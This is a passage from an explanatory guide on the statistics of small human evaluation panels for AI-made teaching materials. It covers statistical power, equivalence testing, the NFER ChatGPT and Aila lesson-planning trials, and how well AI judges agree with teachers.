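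Suppose model A doubles those odds compared with model B. If model B's scores are spread evenly around 3, the average rises by about 0.4 points. But if 60% of model B's scores are already 5, 30% are 4 and 10% are 3, the share of 5s rises to 75% and the average rises by only 0.2 points. An ordinal model would give the same estimate of improvement in both cases, which is useful when competent AI materials mostly score near the top of the scale. The many-facet Rasch model is closely related to the ordinal model.

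Ordinal models can include the same terms for taste and quiz quality, and they have the same problem with three raters. They also require estimates of the thresholds, which are poor for levels that the teachers hardly used. With a small panel, fitting both kinds of model and showing the raw counts of each score is sensible. If the two models lead to different conclusions, there is probably too little data to settle the question.

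### Testing several criteria

If the two models are equally good and the department tests ten independent criteria at the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference. The chance that all ten tests show none is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance of at least one false finding is 40%. With 28 criteria, as in the study of basketball lesson plans, it would be 76%.

Criteria are rarely independent, partly because of the halo effect, so the chance of a false finding is usually below 40%. But a false finding may appear on several criteria at once and look like strong evidence.

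The simplest protection is to choose one main criterion before anyone sees the scores and treat the others as background. If all ten criteria matter equally, the *Bonferroni correction* tests each at 0.5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5% or less. *Holm's method* does the same with slightly more power. It tests the smallest p-value at 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at 0.05 ÷ 9 and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. However, testing at 0.5% raises the 2.8 in the power formula to about 3.65, so a difference has to be 30% larger for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. Neither correction fixes a test that ignores dependence among the scores.

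Researchers who use several criteria also need to check agreement on each one before they interpret a difference. In *Narrowing the Gap* (2025), four experts judged 800 AI responses to novices on seven criteria. Extra training raised the share of one open model's responses judged "Socratic" (guiding the student towards the answer) by 11 percentage points. But the experts' agreement on that criterion, measured by AC1, was −0.12, which is worse than chance. They evidently had different ideas of what counts as Socratic, so other experts might not have seen any improvement. The same training raised the share of responses that met the selectivity criterion by 33 points. The experts' agreement on that criterion was 0.56, so this gain is much more believable.

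### Simulations that track the raters

Several researchers have used simulations to work out how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, concluded that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. For some measures, it was better to have as many as 100 people rate each of a small number of items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that in every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. But the best split depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a study that only checks whether a model matches the majority verdict gains more from extra items than from extra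 raters.

Those simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if a new set of people had rated each item. Homan and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters.

They started with 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. From these ratings they simulated two AI models. Model A's answers followed the human ratings, and model B's were the same except for 30% that were changed at random. Model A was better by design, and a good study should detect the difference. The researchers then drew many samples in two ways, either picking new raters for every conversation or using one panel for all the conversations, as in a real study.

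With 5,000 ratings, from 40 raters on each of 125 conversations, the p-value for matching the majority verdict was 0.019 when the simulation ignored which rater gave each rating. Tracking the raters raised it to 0.045, which is barely significant. When the difference between the models was smaller (20% of answers changed), 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result without tracking raters, but no budget up to 50,000 ratings was enough with tracking.

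Pandita and colleagues also studied social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with a separate set of raters for each batch. When the simulation kept the batches together, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and doubled to 1,000 on three others. The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only certain numbers of ratings, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. Both figures are for the same batched ratings, so the increase shows how much an analysis that ignores the batches underestimates the number needed, not that dividing raters into groups is a bad design.

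The researchers repeated the safety simulation with only five of the 123 raters, which is closer to the size of a teachers' panel. The p-values then behaved much like those for the toxicity data, where each comment also had few raters. But a simulation that draws 40 raters from a pool of five reuses the same five people, so it can't show how a sixth person would have judged the conversations.

The ratings in these studies were about safety, toxicity and offensiveness, on which people may disagree more, or differently, than teachers do about quizzes. The human ratings also served as the answer key that the AI models had to match, whereas the department's teachers score the models' work directly. The department therefore shouldn't copy the studies' numbers, including the advice to have more than ten raters per item. When a study compares average scores, the variance formula implies that the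 number of different teachers matters more than the number who score each quiz, which is why the design with 12 teachers in groups of three works so well. Ignoring who gave which score made the evidence in these studies look stronger than it was, and that general warning still applies to the department.

### A "properly powered" panel of four

*Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (Fang, 2026) describes a dataset published in June 2026 as, to the contributors' knowledge, the largest "properly powered" expert evaluation of its task. That is an ambitious claim for a panel of four experienced curriculum specialists. They judged educational materials from five families of open AI models, for three age bands and on three dimensions of quality, in a fully crossed design.

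The description doesn't give the number of materials, the size of difference the study was meant to detect or a power calculation, so readers can't use it to check the claim. They can still work out which version of the claim is plausible.

If the claim is about these four specialists, it could well be true. With the variances used for the quizzes and 100 materials from each model, the study would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.3 points in the four specialists' average scores. More materials would allow it to detect smaller differences.

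The claim is very unlikely to be true if it is about curriculum specialists in general. With the same variances, a study with four specialists would reach 80% power only for differences of nearly a full point or more, even if they judged an unlimited number of materials. The claim could hold if specialists had almost identical tastes, but four people are too few to show that they do.

The number of comparisons matters too. Five model families make ten pairs, and testing every pair in each age band and on each dimension would take 90 tests. At the 5% level, about four or five would be significant even if all the models were equally good. A study with enough power for one overall comparison may have far too little for one pair of models in one age band, especially after a correction for 90 tests.

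Researchers who describe their study as well powered should state the difference it could detect, the variances they assumed and whether they treated the raters as fixed or random. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for reporting studies of this kind, asks for the numerical results of the power calculation and a link to the script that produced them.

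## What a small panel can and cannot establish

A trial can have a large sample for one question and a small panel for another. In 2024, 259 science teachers from 68 English secondary schools took part in an experiment on preparing lessons with ChatGPT. That was enough teachers to measure planning time well, but only five teachers assessed lesson quality, by ranking the materials for 30 lessons.

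*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial run by the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). Teachers in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing science lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13), 31% less than the 81.5 minutes spent by teachers in the group avoiding generative AI. The researchers also found "no evidence to suggest" that the quality of the two groups' materials differed. This finding is more reassuring the smaller the difference the panel could have detected.

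### How the panel ranked the lessons

According to Roy, Aston and colleagues' study plan, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, NFER randomly assigned half the schools to each group. Teachers would then send in everything they had used for three lessons from the last five weeks of the trial, and NFER would draw 40 of these lessons at random, 20 from each group.

Five science teachers would each score 16 lessons alone, without knowing which group a lesson came from. This would give 80 scores, two for each of the 40 lessons. Each score would be out of 20, with up to five points each for clarity, for engaging students and checking their understanding, for fit to the class, and for scientific accuracy. The teachers would then meet in a workshop, discuss the lessons in bands of similar scores, and agree on a ranking from 1 to 40.

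Fewer materials arrived than NFER had hoped. Miller reports in *History with HAL 9000* that the panel ranked 15 lessons from each group. Three of its members had taught science for more than 20 years, and the other two were earlier in their careers.

The plan was to compare the ranks with a *Mann-Whitney test*, which pairs every lesson from one group with every lesson from the other and counts how often each group's lesson ranks higher. With 15 lessons in each group, there are 225 pairs, and each group should win about 112 if they are equally good. At the 5% level, the difference is significant only if one group wins at least 161. The ChatGPT lessons could therefore have lost 160 pairs and the result would still have been "no evidence of a difference". Their average rank would then have been 18.7, against 12.3 for the other lessons (where 1 is best).

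The usual power formula leads to the same conclusion. With 20 lessons per group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. With 15, the difference would have to be about 1.06 standard deviations, which means that a random lesson from the better group would score higher than a random lesson from the other 77% of the time. If ChatGPT had lowered quality by half a standard deviation, the panel would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Roy and colleagues had calculated their sample size to detect a difference in planning time, not quality.

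Rating error increases the required difference in actual quality. The formula uses the standard deviation of the scores, which vary partly because raters make errors. If the scores have a reliability of 0.60, the lessons' actual quality has to differ by 1.06 ÷ √0.60, or about 1.4 standard deviations of that quality. The two scores each lesson received before the workshop could provide an estimate of reliability, but the final ranks can't, because the panel agreed on them together.

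### What the trial compared

This design was better in several respects than those of most studies of AI materials. Random assignment made the two groups of teachers similar at the start, and assigning whole schools made it less likely that a teacher in the comparison group would borrow a colleague's ChatGPT worksheet. Teachers had actually taught the lessons. According to Poet and Aston's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, the panel also didn't know the purpose of the project, so its members had no reason to look for signs of AI.

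Randomisation balanced the full group of 259 teachers, but the 30 lessons came from at most 30 of them. Those teachers also chose which lessons to send. Poet and Aston, who both worked on the trial, think the teachers probably sent the ones they were happiest with. If so, the panel was unlikely to see any lesson that ChatGPT had spoiled.

Many of the ChatGPT group's lessons may also have been made with little or no help from ChatGPT. Teachers in the group typically used it for about a third of their Year 7 and 8 lessons, most often to plan a single activity. Roy and colleagues assumed that these teachers would send in lessons made with ChatGPT. If the lessons they sent were typical of the group's, only about five of the 15 involved it. If quality fell by one standard deviation in those five, the group's average would fall by a third of a standard deviation, which the panel had about a one-in-seven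 chance of detecting.

This dilution matters less to a head teacher who wants to know what happens when a school encourages its staff to use ChatGPT, since those teachers would probably use it selectively too. It matters much more to anyone who wants to know whether ChatGPT's materials are as good as a teacher's, which the trial can't establish because the panel saw the materials only after teachers had checked and adapted them. Miller describes AI's part in lesson planning as "moderated through the teacher". The teachers also used the free ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old.

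Teachers' own opinions were similar to the panel's result. According to Miller, 52% of the 69 teachers who answered the final survey thought the quality of their materials was similar, 26% higher and 22% slightly lower. These teachers knew how they had made the materials, so their answers are weaker evidence than a blind ranking, but they make a very large fall in quality less likely.

Whittaker, in *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%*, quotes the announcement of the results, which included the appropriate advice that the finding on quality, though promising, "should be treated with caution" because the sample of materials was limited.

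### From "no evidence" to "without harming quality"

Later descriptions of the trial dropped some of this caution. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in English schools, paid for the trial jointly with the Hg Foundation. The Hg Foundation had also funded the ChatGPT guide that the teachers used. EEF's summary for schools, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, reports a "high security rating" for the result on planning time. The rating is EEF's measure of how far to trust a finding. The summary also concludes that teachers could save time "without reducing the quality of their lessons", but the rating applies only to the result on time.

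In October 2026 the charity published a second trial, also run by NFER, with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. It tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. Teachers in the Aila group spent about 49 minutes less per week on preparation than those in the comparison group. In the press release *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, EEF's chief executive, Becky Francis, said two trials had now shown that AI can save teachers time "without harming quality".

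The Aila trial also had a blind check on quality. When recruitment began, EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool can* described a planned independent panel that wouldn't know whether a teacher had used Aila. The results page, EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, reports that the Aila group's resources were "no worse" than the others. It doesn't give the number of assessors, how many lessons they read or how much worse the resources could have been and still counted as "no worse". Readers would need those three figures before relying on the finding.

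Dilution is an even bigger problem here, because teachers in the Aila group used the tool for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week. Even if Aila made those lessons a full standard deviation worse, the average score in a typical sample of the group's lessons would fall by only 0.07 standard deviations. The power formula gives 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.07)², or 3,200 lessons from each group, for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Assessors could avoid the dilution by reading only lessons planned with Aila, but they would then be comparing lessons that teachers chose to plan with Aila against a more ordinary mix.

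The comparison group could also use any other AI tool, so "no worse" means no worse than lessons that might have come partly from ChatGPT. The earlier trial compared ChatGPT with no generative AI, so the second trial doesn't simply repeat it.

Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, describe the Aila result as "no difference in the quality" and say that the whole time saving came from 7% of lessons. The comparison group spent about 199 minutes a week on preparation, and 7% of that is only 14 minutes. To account for the full 49-minute saving, those lessons would otherwise have had to take about a quarter of the week's preparation time. This is possible, because Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which takes much longer than adapting old ones. But such lessons would be unusual, and a panel that read few of them would learn little about their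 quality.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), uses similar wording, listing less time on planning "without reducing lesson quality" among its key findings. It would be more accurate to say that in the two English trials, teachers encouraged to use an AI tool spent less time preparing, and blind assessors did not detect a fall in quality.

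### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that two sources are equally good, and data from a small study will rarely contradict that assumption. An *equivalence test* instead assumes that the sources differ by enough to matter, which a small study usually has too little data to rule out.

The first step is to set the margin. Suppose the science department decides in advance that it would accept AI quizzes that score up to 0.3 points lower than its textbook's. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores between the two sources. If the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the department can call the sources equivalent. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.

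Suppose the AI quizzes average 3.7 and the textbook's 3.8, with 20 quizzes from each and the same three teachers scoring them all. With the variances used earlier, the standard error is 0.24 for a conclusion about these three teachers, and the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.3. The ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the AI quizzes could still be half a point worse. With the same averages from 100 quizzes per source, the interval would shrink to −0.28 to 0.08, and the department could claim equivalence. These are two of four possible results:

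| 90% interval for AI minus textbook | Ordinary test | Conclusion with a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 to 0.30 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| −0.28 to 0.08 | Not significant | Equivalent |
| −0.25 to −0.05 | Significant | Worse, but by too little to matter |
| −0.90 to −0.40 | Significant | Worse by more than the department accepts |

The department wouldn't mind if the AI quizzes were much better, so it can use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only that the lower end of the interval is above −0.3. "No worse than" is the natural way to report a successful test, so the phrase needs a stated margin.

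If the two sources really are equal, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes roughly this many materials from each:

n = 2 × (2.93 ÷ margin in standard deviations)²

The 2.93 is the sum of 1.645, for the two 5% tests, and 1.28, for the 80% chance of passing both. A margin of half a standard deviation requires about 70 materials per source, and a margin of 0.3 requires about 190. A non-inferiority test requires fewer, about 50 and 140 for the same margins. With the 15 lessons per group in the ChatGPT trial, the smallest workable equivalence margin would have been about 1.1 standard deviations. Even if the groups had had identical averages, the 90% interval would have been about ±0.62 standard deviations.

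An equivalence margin is also easier to set for scores than for ranks. A head of department can judge whether a loss of one point out of 20 matters, but a fall of three places in a ranking could reflect a small or large difference in quality. The panel's first scores would therefore have suited an equivalence test better than its final ranking.

A badly run comparison can make two sources look alike and so pass an equivalence test. If teachers hardly use the tool, or if raters give nearly everything a 4, the difference will be close to zero and the interval may well fit inside the margin. The department can guard against the second problem by mixing in a few quizzes that it knows to be weak. If the panel doesn't score these clearly lower, its finding of equivalence means little. The margin should also be set in points, because a margin of half a standard deviation grows when the scores are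 noisy, so careless rating would make the test easier to pass.

The next EEF trial, described in *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, will be a good opportunity to use this method. It will study guidance on using Copilot in English colleges and is due to run from February to May 2027. The study's question is whether the guidance can save time "without reducing the quality of teaching materials". About half of the teachers will be asked for materials to assess. If the evaluators publish a margin before they see the assessments, they will be able to answer that question directly.

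### When a panel finds no errors

If a panel finds no errors in 40 randomly chosen quizzes, up to about 7% of all the model's quizzes could still plausibly contain one. When a share p of all its quizzes contain an error, the chance that 40 random ones are all clean is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. The *rule of three* approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of materials, which here gives 7.5%.

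That limit assumes that the raters notice every error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be twice as high:

| Materials with no errors found | Upper limit if raters catch every error | Upper limit if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 40 | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Suppose the department will let students use the quizzes unchecked only if at least 95% have no factual errors. To support that figure, its teachers would have to review 59 quizzes in a row without finding an error if they catch every flawed quiz, and 119 if they catch half of them.

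Planting known errors in the quizzes shows roughly what share the teachers catch, but a small test leaves wide uncertainty. If they find five out of ten, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 19% to 81%. Having several teachers check each quiz helps more. If three teachers each independently catch half the errors, together they catch 87.5%. When no errors are found in 40 quizzes, the upper limit on the share of quizzes with errors then falls from 14% to about 8%. The improvement would be smaller if the teachers shared misconceptions.

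Finding no errors in hundreds of materials supports a claim only about materials of the same kind. In the study by Xia and colleagues, all 414 feedback messages got full marks for correctness. By the same calculation, the error rate is probably below 0.7% if the coders missed nothing. But every message was about the same chemistry problem, so this figure may not apply to feedback on other topics.

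Miller reports that in the ChatGPT trial, NFER checked teachers' ChatGPT transcripts in the three cases where the panel questioned the accuracy of the science, and found no inaccuracies. This suggests that ChatGPT wasn't the source of any errors in those cases. But it is very weak evidence about ChatGPT's accuracy in general, because three clean transcripts would be compatible with an error rate of up to 63% even if NFER had picked them at random.

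### When most of a panel prefers one tool

A report that "80% of teachers" prefer a tool may be based on eight teachers out of ten. The exact 95% confidence interval for that result is 44% to 97%, so slightly fewer than half of all teachers might prefer the tool. (Wilson's method, a common alternative that is less cautious with small numbers, gives 49% to 94%.) With 80 of 100 teachers, the exact interval would be 71% to 87%. All these intervals assume that the teachers are a random sample, which volunteers seldom are.

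Even a unanimous panel of five is weak evidence of what teachers in general prefer. If teachers were evenly split, the chance that all five would prefer the AI quizzes is 1 in 32, as is the chance that all five would prefer the textbook's. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. Five raters can't reach the usual 5% threshold even when they all agree, but six unanimous raters can (p = 0.03).

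Five teachers can provide stronger evidence by scoring the quizzes than by voting on them. With the same lead and spread as in the earlier example of three teachers (0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between teachers), the 95% interval for five is about 0.2 to 1.0, which excludes zero. The scores show that the five teachers' preferences were similar in size, which a vote leaves out. With so few teachers, however, the interval depends heavily on the assumption that preferences are roughly normally distributed.

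### What small panels do well

Small panels are good at finding common faults. If 10% of a model's quizzes have a certain fault, a random sample of 20 will include at least one example 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A teacher who notices the fault only half the time it appears will find at least one example 64% of the time, and three such teachers working independently will do so 84% of the time. Rare faults are much harder to find, because one that affects 1% of quizzes will appear in a sample of 20 only 18% of the time.

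Even one rater can show that a fault exists. If a teacher reports that an answer key is wrong, anyone can check it against a textbook, and if the teacher is right, the vendor can no longer claim that its keys are always correct. Kim and colleagues needed only one expert to show that some of their AI-written reading passages gave away the answers. That expert couldn't tell them how common the problem was, but they could change the prompt and see whether the problem recurred.

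A practice round with two or three teachers is also enough to show that a criterion is unclear and needs rewriting before a larger study.

A study can also detect very large differences with a small sample. With ten materials from each source, it has almost a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 standard deviations in the panel's scores. Some differences are that large, such as those between a current model and one from several years ago. The conclusion applies only to the raters on the panel, but if every rater sees a gap that large, other teachers will probably see it too.

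How much evidence the department needs also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If it wants to try AI quizzes for half a term, with a teacher checking each one, 20 quizzes with no serious faults are a reasonable basis for starting. The trial will produce many more quizzes to check, and the department can easily go back to the textbook. A ministry that wants to buy the tool for every school needs a much larger study.

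### Repeating human evaluations

Repeating a study with new raters can show whether a panel's result would hold elsewhere. In the ReproHum project, language technology researchers at several labs rerun published human evaluations. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of the human evaluations in their field could be repeated from the published information alone, and about 20% with help from the original researchers. They also reviewed the evaluations that labs had repeated and found that both the scores and the conclusions often differed from the originals.

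In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024), Thomson, Reiter and Belz report flaws in every experiment they had selected for repetition. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's output for the raters to judge. Others had excluded participants without a rule set in advance, or had reported numbers that didn't match their data. The project therefore changed its plan. The labs would first correct and standardise each experiment, then run it twice so that they could compare two sound versions.

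These evaluations mostly covered summaries, translations and similar texts, so the percentages may not apply to education. But a study of AI lesson plans can go wrong in the same ways. If someone pastes model A's quizzes into the files labelled model B, the raters can't know, and the mistake won't show up in any agreement coefficient. A second person should compare a few of the files with the original outputs before rating starts.

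Two sound studies can also reach different conclusions by chance. Suppose two departments each compare 20 quizzes from model A with 20 from model B, and each has a one-in-three chance of detecting the true difference. Exactly one of them will get a significant result 44% of the time (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). The departments should compare the sizes of the two differences and their intervals, and preferably combine the data, rather than conclude that one study refuted the other.

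### What to report

Other people can judge or repeat a study only if they know what the researchers did. Two checklists cover most of what they need. The *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* (GRRAS), from 2011, come from health research and have 15 items. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, the template mentioned earlier, is longer. This is how the science department could answer some of their main questions:

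| Item | Checklist | What the department might write |
|---|---|---|
| Which raters the study is meant to represent | GRRAS | "Science teachers at our school" |
| Number of materials and how they were selected | Both | "20 topics drawn at random from 60, one quiz per source on each" |
| How the sample size was chosen | Both | "20 topics was the most that three teachers could rate in a day" |
| Raters' background, recruitment and training | Both | "Three volunteers, 4 to 22 years of teaching, eight practice quizzes" |
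| Whether raters worked independently | GRRAS | "Yes, until all scores were in" |
| Agreement, with a measure of its uncertainty | GRRAS | "ICC for one rater 0.30, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.59" |
| The definition of each criterion and the exact question | Datasheet | The full rubric, as the teachers saw it |
| Whether the plan was registered in advance | Datasheet | "Yes, including the main criterion" |
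| Ethical review and any personal data | Datasheet | "The quizzes contained no student data" |

"The most that three teachers could rate in a day" is an honest and good reason for a sample size, even if it is unflattering. Readers who see it will know not to expect much statistical power.

Registering the plan also fixes which hypothesis the study tests. The registry entry for the ChatGPT trial, ISRCTN's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), gives the hypothesis that the quality of the two groups' materials "will not be equal". NFER therefore planned to look for a difference, and failing to find one would not show that the groups were equal. (The entry dates from July 2024, when the trial was nearly over, so it isn't a prospective registration.) Neither checklist includes an equivalence margin, so a department hoping to report that AI quizzes are "no worse" should add one to its registered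 plan.

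## Using an AI judge alongside a small human panel

An AI model can write 2,000 quizzes in far less time than three teachers need to check 100. A common plan is to have the teachers rate a sample, compare their ratings with an AI judge's, and let the judge score the rest if the two agree well enough.

This works only if the teachers' sample represents the quizzes that only the judge will rate. The department should therefore draw the sample at random from each source, after finalizing the judge's instructions. If it keeps adjusting the instructions until the judge's ratings match the teachers' on 100 quizzes, that agreement is weak evidence about the other 1,900. The sample also needs enough faulty quizzes to show whether the judge detects faults. Some quizzes need ratings from several teachers, because otherwise the department can't tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or just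 one teacher's opinion.

### Oak's judge of quiz questions

Oak National Academy built an AI judge to check lessons from Aila, its lesson-planning assistant. In *Auto-Evaluation*, Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024) describe how the judge, which used GPT-4o, scored 4,985 lessons on 24 criteria. They compared the judge with teachers on one criterion, whether the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are close enough to the right one to be challenging.

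Oak recruited 20 teachers from its own staff, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each scored questions in their own subject on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave reasons. The researchers had assigned questions without separating primary from secondary expertise, so they excluded one teacher's scores. That left 311 questions, each scored by one teacher.

The judge was much stricter than the teachers, so the researchers studied the teachers' reasons. One question asked for a positive effect of multinational food companies, and offered one positive effect and three negative ones. A student could answer it without knowing any geography. The researchers added patterns like this to the judge's instructions, along with examples, and ran it again:

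| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa with teachers | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Mean squared error | 3.83 | 2.95 |
| Judge gave the same score as the teacher | 19% | 27% |
| Judge gave a lower score | 75% | 62% |
| Judge gave a higher score | 6% | 11% |

Both columns cover the same 311 questions, and the teachers' reasons also came from these questions. Clark and colleagues report no test on new questions, so part of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to this set. Some of the gain would probably carry over to other questions, because a pattern such as one positive option among three negative ones can occur in any subject.

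Even at face value, the alignment is weak. A mean squared error of 2.95 means that the judge was typically about 1.7 points away from the teacher on a five-point scale. If the teachers' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a judge that gave every question a 3 would have a mean squared error of only 2. (Its kappa would be zero, which is a good reason to report both.)

Clark and colleagues see the judge's strictness as an advantage because it makes problems more likely to be flagged. *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons* (Clark, Henkel and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the study, has figures that help to test this. The judge gave a 1 to 78% of the questions that teachers scored 1, both before and after its instructions were changed. But only 22% of the judge's 1s matched a teacher's 1 after the change, up from 19%. The new instructions therefore hardly changed how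 well the judge found the worst questions, and anyone following up its 1s would still mostly be checking questions that a teacher had scored higher.

Oak also added the findings to Aila's instructions, as Clark (2025) explains in *How do we ensure our AI-generated resources are high-quality?* This is a sensible way to improve the quizzes, but it makes the judge's later scores harder to interpret. Aila now follows the same rules that the judge applies, so the quizzes could score higher even if teachers saw no improvement. Only new ratings from teachers could show whether teachers also find the quizzes better.

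### The human ceiling

We can't tell how much worse Oak's judge did than a second teacher would have, because no two teachers rated the same question. A study with several raters per item can estimate the *human ceiling*, which is how well one rater predicts the others.

Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, had four people with science backgrounds rate 100 images of university lecture boards from 1 to 10. They correlated each person's scores with the average of the other three, and took the mean of the four correlations as the ceiling. They then correlated two AI judges' scores with the average of all four people:

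| Criterion | Human ceiling | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.45 | 0.29 (64% of ceiling) | 0.31 (70%) |
| Organisation | 0.40 | 0.12 (31%) | 0.45 (112%) |
| Visual elements | 0.62 | 0.65 (106%) | 0.76 (123%) |

A judge can exceed 100% because the ceiling describes a typical person, whose ratings vary a lot by chance. The comparison also slightly favours the AI, since an average of four people is steadier than an average of three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a judge as good as a typical rater would reach about 103% for visual elements and 106% for organisation. Claude, at 106% for visual elements, is therefore roughly level with a person.

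The ceiling can hide large differences between raters. For visual elements, two raters' scores correlated with the others' at about 0.44 and the other two raters' at about 0.8, so Gemini did better than the average rater but not the best two. For readability, one rater's correlation was only 0.20. When raters agree this little, reaching the ceiling means little, and the department would do better to clarify its rubric before testing any judge.

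A judge can score consistently across its own runs without agreeing closely with people. Claude scored one board 5,000 times and gave readability an 8 or a 9 every time, but its agreement with people on readability fell well short of the ceiling. Good agreement on a criterion also doesn't show that the criterion is important. Claude matched people best on visual elements, but across 56 courses its scores for them correlated only 0.10 with students' ratings of how clearly the lecturer taught, compared with 0.43 for its readability scores.

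### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for how close a judge must come to the human ceiling. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters.

Suppose teachers A, B and C have all rated the same 100 quizzes. With A left out, the judge is closer to B and C on 12 quizzes, A is closer on 16, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 84% of quizzes, and A does at least as well as the judge on 88%. The judge is 4 points behind, but the test allows it a margin because it is much cheaper. It counts as beating A if there is enough evidence that it is behind by less than the margin. The test repeats this with B and then C left out, corrects for making three comparisons, and passes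 the judge if it beats at least half of the teachers, which here means two.

The result depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points when the raters are experts, 15 for trained non-experts and 10 for crowd workers. In the example, the judge beats A with a margin of 20 points (p = 0.002) but not with 10 (p = 0.13). In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed with margins above 30 points and nearly every model failed with margins below 5. The department should therefore choose and justify its margin before seeing the results. A judge that passes can still be somewhat worse than the department's teachers.

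The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 materials. With two raters, leaving one out means comparing the judge with a single person, so that person's quirks decide the result. If a school has only one expert, a variant of the test can check whether the judge or some less expert raters come closer to the expert's ratings. In either version, the judge passes more easily when the raters are weak, so a study should also report how well its raters agree.

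An AI judge is also harder to test when most of the material is good. In one set of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, although its overall correlation with the experts was 0.12. A judge that gave every quiz a 5 could pass the same way. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight.

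*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to panels whose members rate different materials. It takes three human ratings of each quiz, replaces one with the judge's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a set amount. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, so if the teachers' alpha is 0.60, it can fall as far as 0.56. A bootstrap shows whether the result would hold for other quizzes. The method would suit a department with 12 teachers working in groups of three, though it usually needs about 100 quizzes.

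Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 sets of human ratings, and the judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised the number of passes to 95, although trying several prompts on the same data gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. They advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations random scores could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

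### Judges that treat sources differently

A judge that passes either test can still be biased towards one source. Jaldi and colleagues compared small and large models as question writers. They also had models judge some of the questions and checked the verdicts against experts'. Experts accepted most of the questions, but Phi-4 mini accepted at most 3% from any source. Mistral Small accepted 98% to 100% of GPT-4's questions.

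Uniform strictness or leniency is fairly easy to correct. It is harder when the error depends on who wrote the material:

| Questions written with the most detailed prompt | Experts accepted | DeepSeek R1 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 96% |
| Llama 2 | 49% | 83% |

The gap between the two sources was 46 points in the experts' ratings and 13 in the judge's. Subtracting the same amount from both of the judge's figures would not change its gap. Most of these judges were small models that a school could run itself, so stronger ones may do better. The department would need human ratings from each source to check this.

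Even high overall agreement doesn't rule out such a bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on judges' raw graded scores produced the most false positives when agreement with people was around 0.80 to 0.90. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but one simulation with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%, instead of the intended 5%.

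The large number of materials makes this worse. Suppose teachers like two models' quizzes equally, but the judge gives model A an extra 0.1 points because its quizzes are longer. With 1,000 quizzes from each model and a standard deviation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference is only 0.034, so the judge's bias looks like a highly significant lead for model A (p = 0.003). Judging more quizzes would lower the p-value further without removing the bias.

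### Correcting the judge's average

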